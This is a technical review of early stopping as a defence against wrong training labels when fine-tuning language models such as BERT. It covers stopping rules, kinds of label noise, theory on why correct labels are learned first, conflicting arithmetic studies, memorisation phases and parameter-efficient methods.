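# Early stopping as a guard against wrong labels in fine-tuning

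## Early stopping, wrong labels and fine-tuning: the basic ideas

In early stopping, the developer of a machine-learning model ends training, or returns to an earlier saved copy, when the model's score on held-out data stops improving. Its usual purpose is to limit overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training examples while it gets worse on new ones. Wrong labels make this problem worse, because a deep neural network can fit even randomly assigned labels. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that networks can do this only after many rounds of training, and that they tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first. A copy saved partway through may therefore be more accurate than the finished model.

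Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large, general body of text and continues training it on a smaller set of examples for one task. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to sort news articles into four topics. Training processes the articles in batches of 32 and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model's predictions agree better with the labels. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, which here means 108,000 articles and 3,375 adjustments. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

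Besides the training set, the experiment had a validation set of 12,000 articles and a test set of 7,600. Training never adjusts parameters on either. Developers use the validation set to choose a checkpoint and the test set to measure how well that checkpoint performs. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set would inflate its score, because it would have scored highest partly by luck.

Zhu and colleagues left errors in both the training and validation labels, since people who cannot afford correct training labels often cannot afford correct validation labels either. Only the test labels were correct. Clean accuracy is measured against correct labels, and it is what the developer wants to improve. Noisy accuracy is measured against held-out labels with the same kinds of error as the training labels, and it is often all the developer can measure. If 40% of the validation labels are wrong,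 a classifier that gets every article right has a noisy accuracy of only 60%, so the level of noisy accuracy means little by itself. Early stopping on noisy accuracy works if the checkpoint that scores highest on it also has high clean accuracy.

### The stopping algorithm

In its usual form the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train on the training set for a fixed interval, often one epoch.
2. Score the current model on the validation set.
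3. If the score beats the best score so far, save a checkpoint and set a counter to zero.
4. If it does not, add one to the counter.
5. Go back to step 1, unless the counter has reached a limit set in advance. In that case, stop.
6. Restore the saved checkpoint and discard the later parameters.

The limit in step 5, called the patience, is the number of evaluations without improvement that the developer allows before training stops. Suppose the validation accuracy at seven successive evaluations is 81, 86, 85, 88, 87, 87 and 86. With a patience of three, training stops after the seventh evaluation and the procedure restores the fourth checkpoint, which scored 88. With a patience of one, training stops after the third evaluation, before the model reaches 88, and the procedure restores the second checkpoint, which scored 86.

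Real validation curves are bumpy. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows one with 16 local minima in the validation error before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest point is at epoch 205. A rule that stopped soon after the first deep dip, at epoch 45, would have missed it, though the validation error would have been only about 1% higher. Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 training runs. The fastest rules matched the best result that any rule found in the same run about 60% of the time, and the slowest did so about 80% of the time. The slowest rules cut the test error by about 4% compared with the fastest, but took about four times as much training. His networks were tiny by present standards, and each problem had at most 7,200 examples, so the percentages may not carry over to fine-tuning a language model, but a single dip is probably still weak evidence that the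 validation error has reached its lowest point.

Software libraries differ in how much of the procedure they perform by default. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* describes how users of the Transformers library set the patience and a threshold that keeps a tiny rise from counting as an improvement. Keras' *EarlyStopping* has a default patience of zero and does not restore the best weights unless told to. If a user changes neither setting, the run ends the first time the score fails to improve and keeps the last parameters, which are not the best ones seen. Zhu and colleagues did without patience altogether. They trained every model until the training loss (the quantity that training drives down) had converged, then reported the checkpoint with the best validation score. This takes more computing time but removes the risk of stopping too soon.

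Why should fewer steps restrain a model at all? The textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* answers with a simple case. A limited number of steps can carry the parameters only a limited distance from where they started. For a linear model with squared error, and under some approximations, stopping after $\tau$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ has about the same effect as training to the end with a penalty of strength $\alpha$ on the squared size of the parameters, where

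$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{\eta\alpha}.$$

Doubling the number of steps corresponds to halving the penalty. Early stopping is more practical because a single run covers every value of $\tau$, while each value of $\alpha$ needs its own run. Its main drawback is that it needs a validation set, whose examples the model cannot train on.

Early stopping is older than deep learning. Morgan and Bourlard (1989), in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, used cross-validation (scoring on held-out data) to prevent overfitting in networks that classified speech sounds. In the mid-1990s Amari, Murata and colleagues proposed a statistical theory of overtraining, and Prechelt compared stopping rules in the same decade. That work dealt with overfitting in general. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) applied early stopping specifically to wrong labels.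 Its method stops training before the network has memorised many of them, then resumes on examples whose labels are almost certainly right. Later work addresses how to find the stopping point when correct validation labels are scarce. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, argues that a validation set with errors is good enough in many typical settings, and *Early Stopping Against Label Noise* (2025) introduces a stopping method called Label Wave.

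### Kinds of label error

How much early stopping can help depends on how the wrong labels arose. For example, a classifier might sort headlines into four topics: politics, business, sport and Africa.

Uniform noise consists of errors made at random, with every wrong class equally likely. An annotator who clicks without reading produces it. If $y$ is the true topic, $\hat{y}$ the given label, $k$ the number of topics and $\varepsilon$ the share of wrong labels, then

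$$p(\hat{y}=j \mid y=i) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{for } j=i \\ \varepsilon/(k-1) & \text{for } j\neq i. \end{cases}$$

With 30% errors and four topics, a sport headline has a 10% chance of landing in each of the other three.

Under class-dependent noise, the errors are still random, but their probability depends only on the true class. For example, annotators might label one in five politics headlines as business, regardless of wording, and never mislabel a sport headline. Researchers often test an extreme version, single-flip noise, in which all mislabeled examples from a class get the same wrong label.

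Input-dependent noise varies with the content of the example. The headline "Minister opens new stadium" will be mislabelled more often than "Parliament passes budget", although both are about politics. Input-dependent errors are systematic if they follow a rule that a model could learn, but some have no such pattern.

Rule-based labelling, also called weak or distant supervision, assigns labels by keyword lists or other heuristics, so its errors are likely to be systematic. Zhu and colleagues used two sets of news headlines labelled this way, one in Hausa and one in Yorùbá. The rule for the class "Africa" used a list of African countries and their capitals. If such a rule labelled the headlines for the invented classifier, it would put "Senegal striker joins Spanish club" under Africa, along with every other sport headline that names an African country.

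Noise is class-preserving if, for every input, the most likely given label is still the most likely true label. Uniform noise over four topics has this property as long as fewer than 75% of the labels are wrong. At 70%, for example, the right topic still receives 30% of the labels and each wrong topic about 23%. Single-flip noise loses the property at 50%, where the one wrong class receives as many labels as the right one. The keyword rule always labels the Senegal headline Africa, so it is not class-preserving, even if such headlines are rare and the overall error rate is low. A dataset therefore can't be judged by its error rate alone.

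These differences determine what a model can do with a wrong label. Suppose the careless annotator labels "Central bank raises rates" as sport. Nothing else in the data predicts that label, so the model can fit it only by storing something specific to that headline. This is called memorisation, and it helps only on the training set. On new headlines about interest rates, the stored exception is useless or harmful, and any harm may lower the validation score.

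A model that learns a wrong rule, however, will repeat the mistake on examples it has never seen. For example, it may learn to answer "Africa" whenever a headline names an African country. If the keyword list that produced the training labels also produced the validation labels, this mistake counts as correct in validation. Accuracy measured against those noisy labels can then keep rising while accuracy measured against correct labels falls.

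Zhu and colleagues found evidence of this difference in each example's training loss at the point of stopping. This loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits the given label. With random errors, it separated wrong labels from correct ones well, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). With keyword labels, it separated them much less well, and BERT fitted correct and wrong labels at similar rates. They suggest, without proving it, that keyword errors are easier to fit because they depend on content.

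### Gain and selection loss

Call the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy in a run the best checkpoint, and call the clean accuracy lost by picking another one the selection loss. The gain from stopping is the clean accuracy of the chosen checkpoint minus that of the final model, and it splits into two parts:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{best} - \text{final}) - \underbrace{(\text{best} - \text{chosen})}_{\text{selection loss}}$$

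Suppose the best checkpoint reaches 90%, the final model has fallen to 80%, and the stopping rule returns a checkpoint at 87%. The selection loss is three points, and the gain over the final model is seven points out of a possible ten. Unlike the selection loss, the gain can be negative. If a rule stopped the same run too early and returned a checkpoint at 76%, the selection loss would be 14 points and the result would be four points worse than without early stopping.

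Early stopping can fail because no checkpoint is much better than the final model. If the best checkpoint scores 81% and the final model 80%, even a perfect stopping rule gains only one percentage point. Amari and colleagues showed that when a network can represent the true relation and has very many examples, even stopping at the optimal time gains little. Dive into Deep Learning likewise reports little benefit when the labels are correct and the classes truly separable, but calls early stopping crucial when the labels are noisy. Even with wrong labels, there may be no good early checkpoint. If a model learns a wrong rule as fast as it learns the right ones, every competent checkpoint will also contain the mistake. This is a direct concern in weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model supplies all the labels for a stronger one.

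Too little patience, a small validation set or wrong validation labels can also make a stopping rule miss a much better checkpoint. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) compared ordinary validation-based stopping, with 6,000 held-out images and a patience of five epochs, against a rule that needs no validation set. The ordinary method did about 2 to 7 points worse, so its selection loss was at least that large. The paper attributes this to the small validation set. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since the standard error of an accuracy measured on 6,000 images is at most about 0.65 of a point. Fluctuations of that size could cause so large a loss only by triggering the stop at a bad moment.

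The table illustrates the identity with results from Zhu and colleagues, given as test accuracy in per cent, averaged over repeated runs. Their closest measure of selection loss is the accuracy lost by choosing the checkpoint with noisy rather than correct validation labels. This probably underestimates selection loss, because choosing with correct labels can also miss the best checkpoint.

| Training labels | Final model | Chosen checkpoint | Gain | Selection loss |
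|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news, correct | 94.07 | 94.40 | 0.33 | not applicable |
| English news, 40% uniform noise | 84.48 | 92.40 | 7.92 | about 0.1 |
| Hausa news, keyword rules, about 50% wrong | 46.98 | 46.97 | −0.01 | about 1 to 2 |

Early stopping could gain almost nothing when the labels were correct. With uniform noise it could gain about eight points, and choosing the checkpoint on the noisy validation set achieved nearly all of that gain. In the Hausa run, choosing with correct validation labels would have given a checkpoint only a point or two better than the final model, and choosing with keyword labels did not achieve even that. The lost accuracy varied a good deal between runs, so its exact size is uncertain. It is still small compared with the gap to the 83.55% that BERT reached on the same Hausa headlines with correct labels, which no checkpoint came near closing.

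## Why correct labels are usually learned before wrong ones

Under uniform noise, BERT's accuracy fell late in training, which suggests that it learned most of what it could from the correct labels before it memorised many of the wrong ones. Much simpler models learn in the same order, and for a linear model a few lines of algebra show why.

### The linear case

Take a model that predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$, where $w$ is its list of weights. It trains on $n$ examples with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is the squared error

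$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. If the steps are very small, the list $f$ of predictions on the training examples changes smoothly:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = K\,(y - f), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{n}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps times their size, and $K$ is a table of how similar each pair of inputs is. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern across the training examples that $K$ merely multiplies by a number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. Any set of labels is a sum of such patterns, and the model learns each pattern independently of the others. The remaining gap on a pattern closes at a rate proportional to $\lambda$, so a model that starts from zero has by time $t$ fitted the share

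$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) gives the same solution in matrix form.

A pattern that many examples share has a large eigenvalue. Suppose there are 20 headlines, some about politics ($+1$) and some about sport ($-1$). One input feature, $s_i$, equals $+1$ or $-1$ according to the true topic. Each headline also has a quirk, a feature that is 1 for that headline and 0 for the other 19. A training step that uses the shared feature to improve the fit to one correctly labelled headline also improves the fit to all the others that are correctly labelled. The weight on a quirk changes only when the model trains on that quirk's headline. The eigenvalues are 1.05 for the shared pattern and 0.05 for the quirks.

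If we round the first to 1, the model has fitted 95% of the shared pattern and 14% of the quirks at $t = 3$, and 100% and 86% at $t = 40$. The model learns common patterns faster than rare ones, and it can fit a randomly wrong label only through a quirk. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes right labels from wrong ones.

### How random errors cancel

Now flip a share $\eta$ of the labels at random. At the start of training, the pull towards the true pattern is the average of $y_i s_i$. Correct labels contribute $+1$ each and wrong ones $-1$, so the average is

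$$(1-\eta) - \eta = 1 - 2\eta .$$

With 20% of labels flipped, the pull towards the true pattern is 0.6 of its full strength, and with 40% flipped it is 0.2, but its direction is still correct. The flipped labels also push on features unrelated to the topic, such as whether a headline contains a number. Those pushes go in both directions and largely cancel, leaving an average of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ headlines. For 10,000 headlines that is about 0.01, a twentieth of the pull towards the true pattern with 40% of labels flipped.

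The 20 headlines show the two speeds competing. For a mislabelled headline, the prediction measured in the direction of its true topic is

$$(1-2\eta)\left(1-e^{-t}\right) - 2(1-\eta)\left(1-e^{-0.05t}\right).$$

With four wrong labels ($\eta = 0.2$), this is $+0.35$ at $t = 3$, so the model predicts the true topic even though it was trained only on the wrong one for that headline. At $t = 40$ it is $-0.78$, and the model has memorised the wrong label. The sign changes at about $t = 9.4$. With eight wrong labels it changes at about $t = 3.5$, so training has to stop earlier when there is more noise.

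With $k$ classes and a share $\varepsilon$ of uniform errors, the pull towards the right class exceeds the pull towards each wrong one by $1 - \varepsilon k/(k-1)$. This difference reaches zero where uniform noise stops being class-preserving, and beyond that point the pull towards each wrong class is stronger. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested the extreme case by replacing every label in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a random wrong digit. Their network scored 0.5% on the test images, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned which digit each image was not.

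The quirks in the headline example never recur, so memorising them doesn't harm predictions on new headlines. Real inputs often share oddities, such as a surname or a turn of phrase. When the model puts weight on an oddity to fit one wrong label, its predictions shift for other inputs that contain the same oddity. Memorising wrong labels lowers clean accuracy only to the extent that this happens.

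*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) quantifies the benefit of early stopping in a related linear problem, recovering a signal from $n$ noisy measurements. If the signal lies entirely within the $p$ fastest-learned directions, a few iterations reduce the error to the noise level times $\sqrt{p/n}$, because the model has not yet fitted the noise in the remaining directions. With $p = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the error is a tenth of the noise level.

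### Proofs for classifiers and networks

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. This loss is based on the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy goes through the same two phases. Their data form two clouds of points centred on $+v$ and $-v$ in $p$ dimensions, where $p is nearly as large as the number of training examples. They redraw a share $\Delta$ of the labels at random. Half of the redrawn labels are correct by chance, so $\eta = \Delta/2$ and the pull towards $v$ is $1 - \Delta$, which is again $1 - 2\eta$.

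If the clouds are narrow enough, with high probability every update during the first phase has a cosine of at least 1/6 with the correct direction $v$. A random direction in so many dimensions would have a cosine near zero. By the end of this phase, the classifier predicts the true class of more than 99.99% of the mislabelled training examples, up from about 50%. If training continues indefinitely, however, it memorises every wrong label.

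The model later starts fitting the wrong labels because cross-entropy weights each example by the gap between the predicted probability and the label. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong. At first the model gives both classes a probability of 50%, so every gap is 0.5 and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by 40 to 10. Once the model gives each true class a probability of 90%, the 80 correct labels have gaps of only 0.1 and contribute 8 in total, while the 20 wrong ones have gaps of 0.9 and contribute 18. The wrong labels now dominate the updates, and there are enough dimensions to fit each of them separately. The theorem covers only the training examples and does not establish how much clean accuracy the model loses by memorising the wrong labels.

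The same paper shows the phases in a deep network. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-34, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network first predicted the true class for many mislabelled photographs and later predicted the wrong labels it had been given.

They then used the early phase without stopping at it. Their method, early-learning regularisation, keeps a running average $t_i$ of the model's past predicted probabilities for each training example, and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement between this average and the current probabilities $p_i$:

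$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 - p_i \cdot t_i\right),$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the term. Suppose there are two classes, and both the current prediction and the average give the true class of a mislabelled example 90%. Cross-entropy pushes against the true class with a strength of 0.9. With $c = 2$, the added term pushes back with 0.8, so almost nothing is left to drive memorisation. On a correctly labelled example the term strengthens the fading push towards the label, and the model goes on learning from it.

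With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 81.9% test accuracy and the regularised version reached 89.2%. With 80% noise, the figures were 53.8% and 73.9%. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs labelled from the surrounding web text, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. But that experiment also used a different network, already trained on other images. The method relies on the early predictions being mostly right. If the model has learned a wrong rule by then, the added term will keep it following that rule.

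Linear models cannot show how a network builds its own features. An earlier paper, *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019), covers networks with far more parameters than training examples. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, the first few iterations fit essentially only the correct labels. To fit the wrong ones, the parameters must move far from their starting values, which takes many more iterations. Early stopping limits how far they move, so it should help with wrong labels. But the analysis applies while the parameters stay close to their starting values, where a network behaves much like a linear model and does little feature learning.

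Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, removed that restriction for a two-layer convolutional network (one that applies the same filters to each part of its input). Each input has a signal part, which is $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ depending on the true class, and a noise part, which is a random vector $\xi_i$ unrelated to the class. They flip each label with a fixed probability below one half, $\tau_+$ for one class and $\tau_-$ for the other. They then split what each filter has learned into one coefficient for the signal and one for each $\xi_i$, and track these coefficients through training.

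At some time $T_1$, the signal coefficients are larger than all the noise coefficients, and the network assigns every example its true class, even if it is mislabelled. Later, as the training loss approaches zero, the noise coefficients overtake the signal on a constant fraction of the examples, and the network gives those examples their wrong labels. Its test error is then at least half the smaller of $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$, so at least 10% if both are 20%.

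Proposition 4.3 in the paper concerns stopping at $T_1$. The test error is then at most

$$e^{-d/(C'n)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each part of the input, $n$ the number of training examples and $C'$ a constant. At the same moment a training loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ separates the correct labels from the wrong ones perfectly. That is the loss of a prediction exactly on the border between the classes, so any example whose label agrees with the prediction falls below it.

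The proposition needs strong assumptions. The signal must be neither much stronger nor much weaker than the noise, meaning that $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(\sigma^2 d)$ stays of constant order, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The network must be wide, and its initial weights and learning rate small. The dimension $d$ must also grow at least as fast as $n^2$, so 1,000 examples would need a million dimensions or more. The test inputs in the lower bound reuse noise vectors from the training set, which guarantees that memorised noise reappears and does harm. Finally, the label errors must be random. Han and colleagues say their analysis does not cover errors that depend on the input.

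The two stages also appeared where these conditions did not strictly hold. One simulation had 100 examples and 2,000 dimensions, well below $n^2$, with a 10% chance of flipping each label. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell to zero and then rose. A standard image network trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and cars, with 20% of labels flipped, showed the same pattern. A method that attributes predictions to parts of the image showed that the network relied on wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and on bits of background at epochs 81 and 121. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports a similar effect inside networks, where corrupted labels add weight during memorisation to directions that were previously weak or unused. These directions probably correspond to the small-$\lambda$ directions in the linear model.

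### Two arithmetic studies that disagree

Arithmetic makes a good test because every question has one right answer, so it is clear which labels are wrong. Two recent studies replaced some of the answers in a training set of sums with wrong ones and measured which answers the network fitted first.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. In their main experiment, 5% of the 40,000 training sums had a wrong answer, with every digit changed. They scored the model on the first digit of its answer. By step 4,000 it got this digit right on nearly all the mislabelled sums, though it had never seen the right answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong digit from the training label instead. In a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", the model also learned the correct answers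 to mislabelled questions before the wrong ones, although its accuracy on those questions never reached 100%.

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports a case in which wrong labels were learned first. The network learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Within the first 200 or so passes through the data, accuracy on the wrong labels rose ahead of accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with all four optimisers tested (the algorithms that turn gradients into updates). Accuracy on new sums rose well after the network had fitted its whole training set. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had already described such late generalisation on small arithmetic datasets with correct labels. Du and colleagues cite it as a reason not to claim that the correct answers always come first.

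| | Du and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Task | four-digit addition, first digit scored | addition modulo 113 |
| Network | transformer, four layers | two-layer network |
| Form of the input | digits | a separate symbol for each number |
| Training examples | 40,000 | about 6,400 |
| Wrong labels | 2% to 10% | up to about 80% |
| Examples per update | 2,048 | all |
| Labels fitted first | correct | wrong |
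| Accuracy on new sums | high before memorisation | rises long after memorisation |

The share of wrong labels is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Liu and Lu saw the wrong labels gain a larger lead when there were fewer of them. They attribute it instead to the number of examples in each update. When every update uses the whole training set, each wrong label pushes in the same direction every time. In small batches, the wrong labels change from one update to the next, and a step that helps to memorise one batch does little for another. Liu and Lu also argue that because the wrong labels form a smaller group, each can receive a larger share of the improvement. This can't be enough by itself, since a smaller group also produces a smaller total push. Full-batch training can't be enough by itself either, since Han and colleagues used it in both their theorem and their simulation, where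 the correct labels were learned first.

Liu and Lu repeated the test on MNIST to show that the effect is not limited to arithmetic. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after the first epoch, which was a single update. After the second epoch, it matched 6.5% and 46.3%. These figures are weak evidence of early memorisation because, as Baygorrea and Gomes point out, a network can match some wrong labels by chance. They also show how to correct for this. If the other nine digits are equally likely as wrong labels, a network that is right on 2.9% of images will match about 97.1/9, or 10.8%, of the wrong labels without having memorised any. The same calculation for the second epoch gives 6.0%. With 20% of labels wrong, chance also accounts for both results to within 0.1 percentage points.

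Chance would match fewer than 1% of the wrong labels in the modular sums, so it cannot explain the result there. The task itself is a more likely cause. In ordinary addition, the leading digits of the two numbers determine the first digit of the answer, except for a possible carry. There are only 16 combinations of leading digits, and each recurs in about 2,500 training sums, so this is a shared pattern with a large $\lambda$. Modular addition with a separate symbol for each number has no such shortcut. Over the full table, a given number $a$ leads to each of the 113 answers exactly once, so knowing $a$ alone doesn't help predict the answer.

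The addition table may even favour the wrong labels at first. Suppose the network begins by learning which answers tend to appear with which numbers. For a correctly labelled sum $a + b = c$, no other number added to $a$ gives $c$, so hardly any other training example supports a link between $a$ and $c$. If the label is a wrong answer $c'$, exactly one other number added to $a$ does give $c'$, and that sum is in the training set about half the time. A wrong label therefore tends to get more support than a correct one. This advantage shrinks as errors become more common, which fits what Liu and Lu saw, but they did not test this explanation. Training their network in small batches, and then on ordinary addition written in digits, would help to separate the two causes.

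Early stopping would have gained little in either study. Du and colleagues' models were still almost perfect on new sums after memorising the wrong answers. Even then, reading out an intermediate layer gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums. The last layers had learned to override the right answer on particular inputs, leaving the general method intact. A stopping rule with little patience could have ended the training of Liu and Lu's network before accuracy on new sums began to rise. Learning correct labels first is therefore not enough to make early stopping worthwhile. The model must also find the useful pattern early, and memorisation must damage its predictions on new inputs.

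### The condition on the wrong labels

The argument also holds only if the wrong labels share no easily learned pattern. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines name an African country and so carry the keyword rule's wrong label. In the linear model, $\lambda$ is about 1 for a pattern shared by all the headlines, about 0.1 for the feature shared by these 100, and 0.001 for a single headline's quirk. If the three are treated as separate patterns, at $t = 3$ the model has fitted 95% of the general pattern, 26% of the keyword rule and 0.3% of the quirks. At $t = 40$ it has fitted 98% of the keyword rule and only 4% of the quirks. A checkpoint that has memorised almost none of the quirks may therefore have learned nearly all of the wrong rule.

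These errors don't cancel either. The factor $1 - 2\eta$ applies within any group of similar inputs as well as to the whole dataset. Every label on the 100 headlines is wrong, so $\eta = 1$, the factor is $-1$, and training pulls the model towards the wrong answer from the first step.

Early stopping can hurt if noise affects the directions a model learns fastest. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) builds a linear model in which noise affects only these directions, which have large eigenvalues. After an early low point, the test error can rise and then fall again late in training as the model learns the slower, cleaner directions, so stopping at the early low point can give a worse result than training to the end. Human annotators may make the same mistake on similar examples, and a weak supervisor's errors may follow whatever rules it has learned, so noise from either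 source could affect the directions learned fastest.

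## How pretrained language models memorise wrong labels during fine-tuning

The networks in the arithmetic studies and in most of the proofs start with small random weights, so they have to build useful features while they learn the task. A pretrained language model already has many of those features. It probably represents headlines about football in similar ways before fine-tuning begins, so a small change to its weights can make it label them all as sport. These shared features don't help it predict a random wrong label, so it still has to store that label as a separate exception.

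The linear model with 20 headlines, four of them wrongly labelled, had fitted 95% of the shared pattern by $t = 3$ and began to predict the wrong labels at about $t = 9.4$. If pretraining strengthens the topic feature so that its eigenvalue rises from about 1 to about 10, the model fits 95% of the pattern by $t = 0.3$ but still begins to predict the wrong labels at about $t = 9.4$. For most of the time in between, its predictions on new headlines barely change.

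### Fitting, settling and memorisation

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, observed a plateau of this kind in BERT and divided fine-tuning on noisy labels into three phases. Their task was named-entity recognition, in which the model classifies each word by whether it is part of a name and, if so, what kind of name, such as a person's or a place's. They randomly changed between 0% and 50% of the training labels in two standard datasets, CoNLL03 (news) and JNLPBA (biomedical text).

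BERT's scores on the training and validation sets rise quickly in the fitting phase, then stay nearly flat in the settling phase. In the memorisation phase, the training score rises again as BERT fits the wrong labels, and the validation score falls. During settling, BERT reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than random guessing would, because it was predicting the true classes of the mislabelled words. With 30% of the CoNLL03 labels wrong, BERT's validation score in this phase was only 0.9% lower than with correct labels.

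Tänzer and colleagues also recorded the epoch in which BERT first predicted each training example's given label. Most of these first successes came in the earliest epochs. None came in the third or fourth epoch at any noise rate, and those after that were mostly on wrong labels. Accuracy on the wrong labels then climbed in steps, which suggests that BERT was fitting them by training repeatedly on the same examples. The settling phase was shorter with more noise, as the linear model would predict.

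RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of similar design, went through the same phases, and RoBERTa resisted the noise best. A BERT with random starting weights had no settling phase, scored lower overall, and fitted more of the wrong labels throughout training. Since it had the same architecture as the pretrained BERT, this is good evidence that the settling phase comes from pretraining.

Pretraining does not always delay memorisation, however. Tänzer and colleagues took an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and it began to memorise wrong labels at once. They used the optimiser and settings they had chosen for BERT, which may not suit an image network. The task also differed, with one label per photograph instead of one per word. The comparison therefore does not show whether the kind of pretraining, the task or the settings made the difference.

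A long settling phase makes the exact stopping point less important. If clean accuracy varies by only half a point between the second and fifth epochs, any checkpoint from that interval is at most half a point worse than the best one there. Using a small validation set to choose among them therefore does little harm. Tänzer and colleagues conclude that training for a fixed number of epochs can be enough. The stopping point mattered more for the small networks that Baygorrea and Gomes trained from scratch on handwritten digits. Their test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and then declined, although measurable memorisation began only around epochs 10 to 12.

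BERT also forgot little of what it had learned. On CoNLL03, it later misclassified about 3% of the training examples it had once classified correctly, compared with 10% for BERT without pretraining and 78% for an older recurrent network. This probably helps keep the validation score steady during settling.

The plateau also gives the developer time to find the wrong labels. After four epochs of fine-tuning, Tänzer and colleagues split the training examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group, choosing the boundary that minimised the sum of squared differences between each loss and its group's average. Treating the high-loss group as mislabelled gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94% with 10% noise and 98% with 50% noise. This works because random wrong labels still have high losses during the plateau. The method would miss wrong labels that BERT had already learned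 to predict.

### Where in the network memorisation happens

The three phases happen one after another during training. Some research on image classifiers proposes that layers also differ, with the early ones learning general features and the last ones memorising exceptions. If language models worked like this, a developer could undo memorisation by resetting only the last layers to an earlier checkpoint.

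Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested the idea on 12 text-classification tasks. They gave 15% of the training examples a random wrong label and fine-tuned four small 12-layer language models for 50 epochs, long enough to memorise nearly all the wrong labels. They also trained a twin of each model on the original labels, so that they could move layers from the twin into the memorising model and count how many of the wrong answers disappeared.

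Replacing even the most effective single layer usually removed fewer than 15% of the memorised wrong labels. In the two tasks that the researchers describe in most detail, removing them all required replacing seven to ten layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, the reverse of the proposed order. The difference was clearest in tasks such as textual entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Topic classification relied more on the later layers. In general, the better a model did on new examples of a task, the deeper in the network it turned mislabelled examples towards their wrong class. A larger model with 24 layers relied most on its middle layers.

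Dankers and Titov checked their methods by forcing memorisation into two layers they had chosen in advance. Layer swapping identified those layers almost every time, as did resetting layers and retraining them on correct labels. Two other methods, one based on gradients and the other on classifiers trained on the model's internal states, ranked a correct layer first only slightly more than 60% of the time. The main finding is based on the more reliable methods.

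These results are consistent with the three phases, because Dankers and Titov compared layers in models that had already memorised the wrong labels. But the results make resetting only some layers look unpromising for many language tasks. Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids this problem because it restores every layer.

### Training only a few parameters

Many developers fine-tune only a small part of a model, mainly to save memory. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to it:

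$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. A typical $768 \times 768$ matrix in BERT has 589,824 entries, while a correction of rank 4 has only 6,144 trainable parameters. Other methods insert small trainable layers called adapters, train only the model's bias terms (BitFit), or add trainable vectors to the input of each layer (prompt tuning).

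Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, compared these methods with full fine-tuning of BERT over 20 epochs. They reported the highest test accuracy in each run and the average over the last few epochs. The difference slightly overstates the most that early stopping could gain, because they found the peak on the test set. The table gives their accuracies, in per cent, with 60% uniform noise on SST-5 (film reviews in five grades) and BANKING77 (bank customers' questions in 77 classes).

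| Method | Parameters trained | SST-5, peak | SST-5, late | BANKING77, peak | BANKING77, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 47.9 | 35.5 | 78.2 | 58.5 |
| Adapter | 0.455% | 47.2 | 38.1 | 80.9 | 67.1 |
| LoRA | 0.111% | 48.2 | 46.1 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
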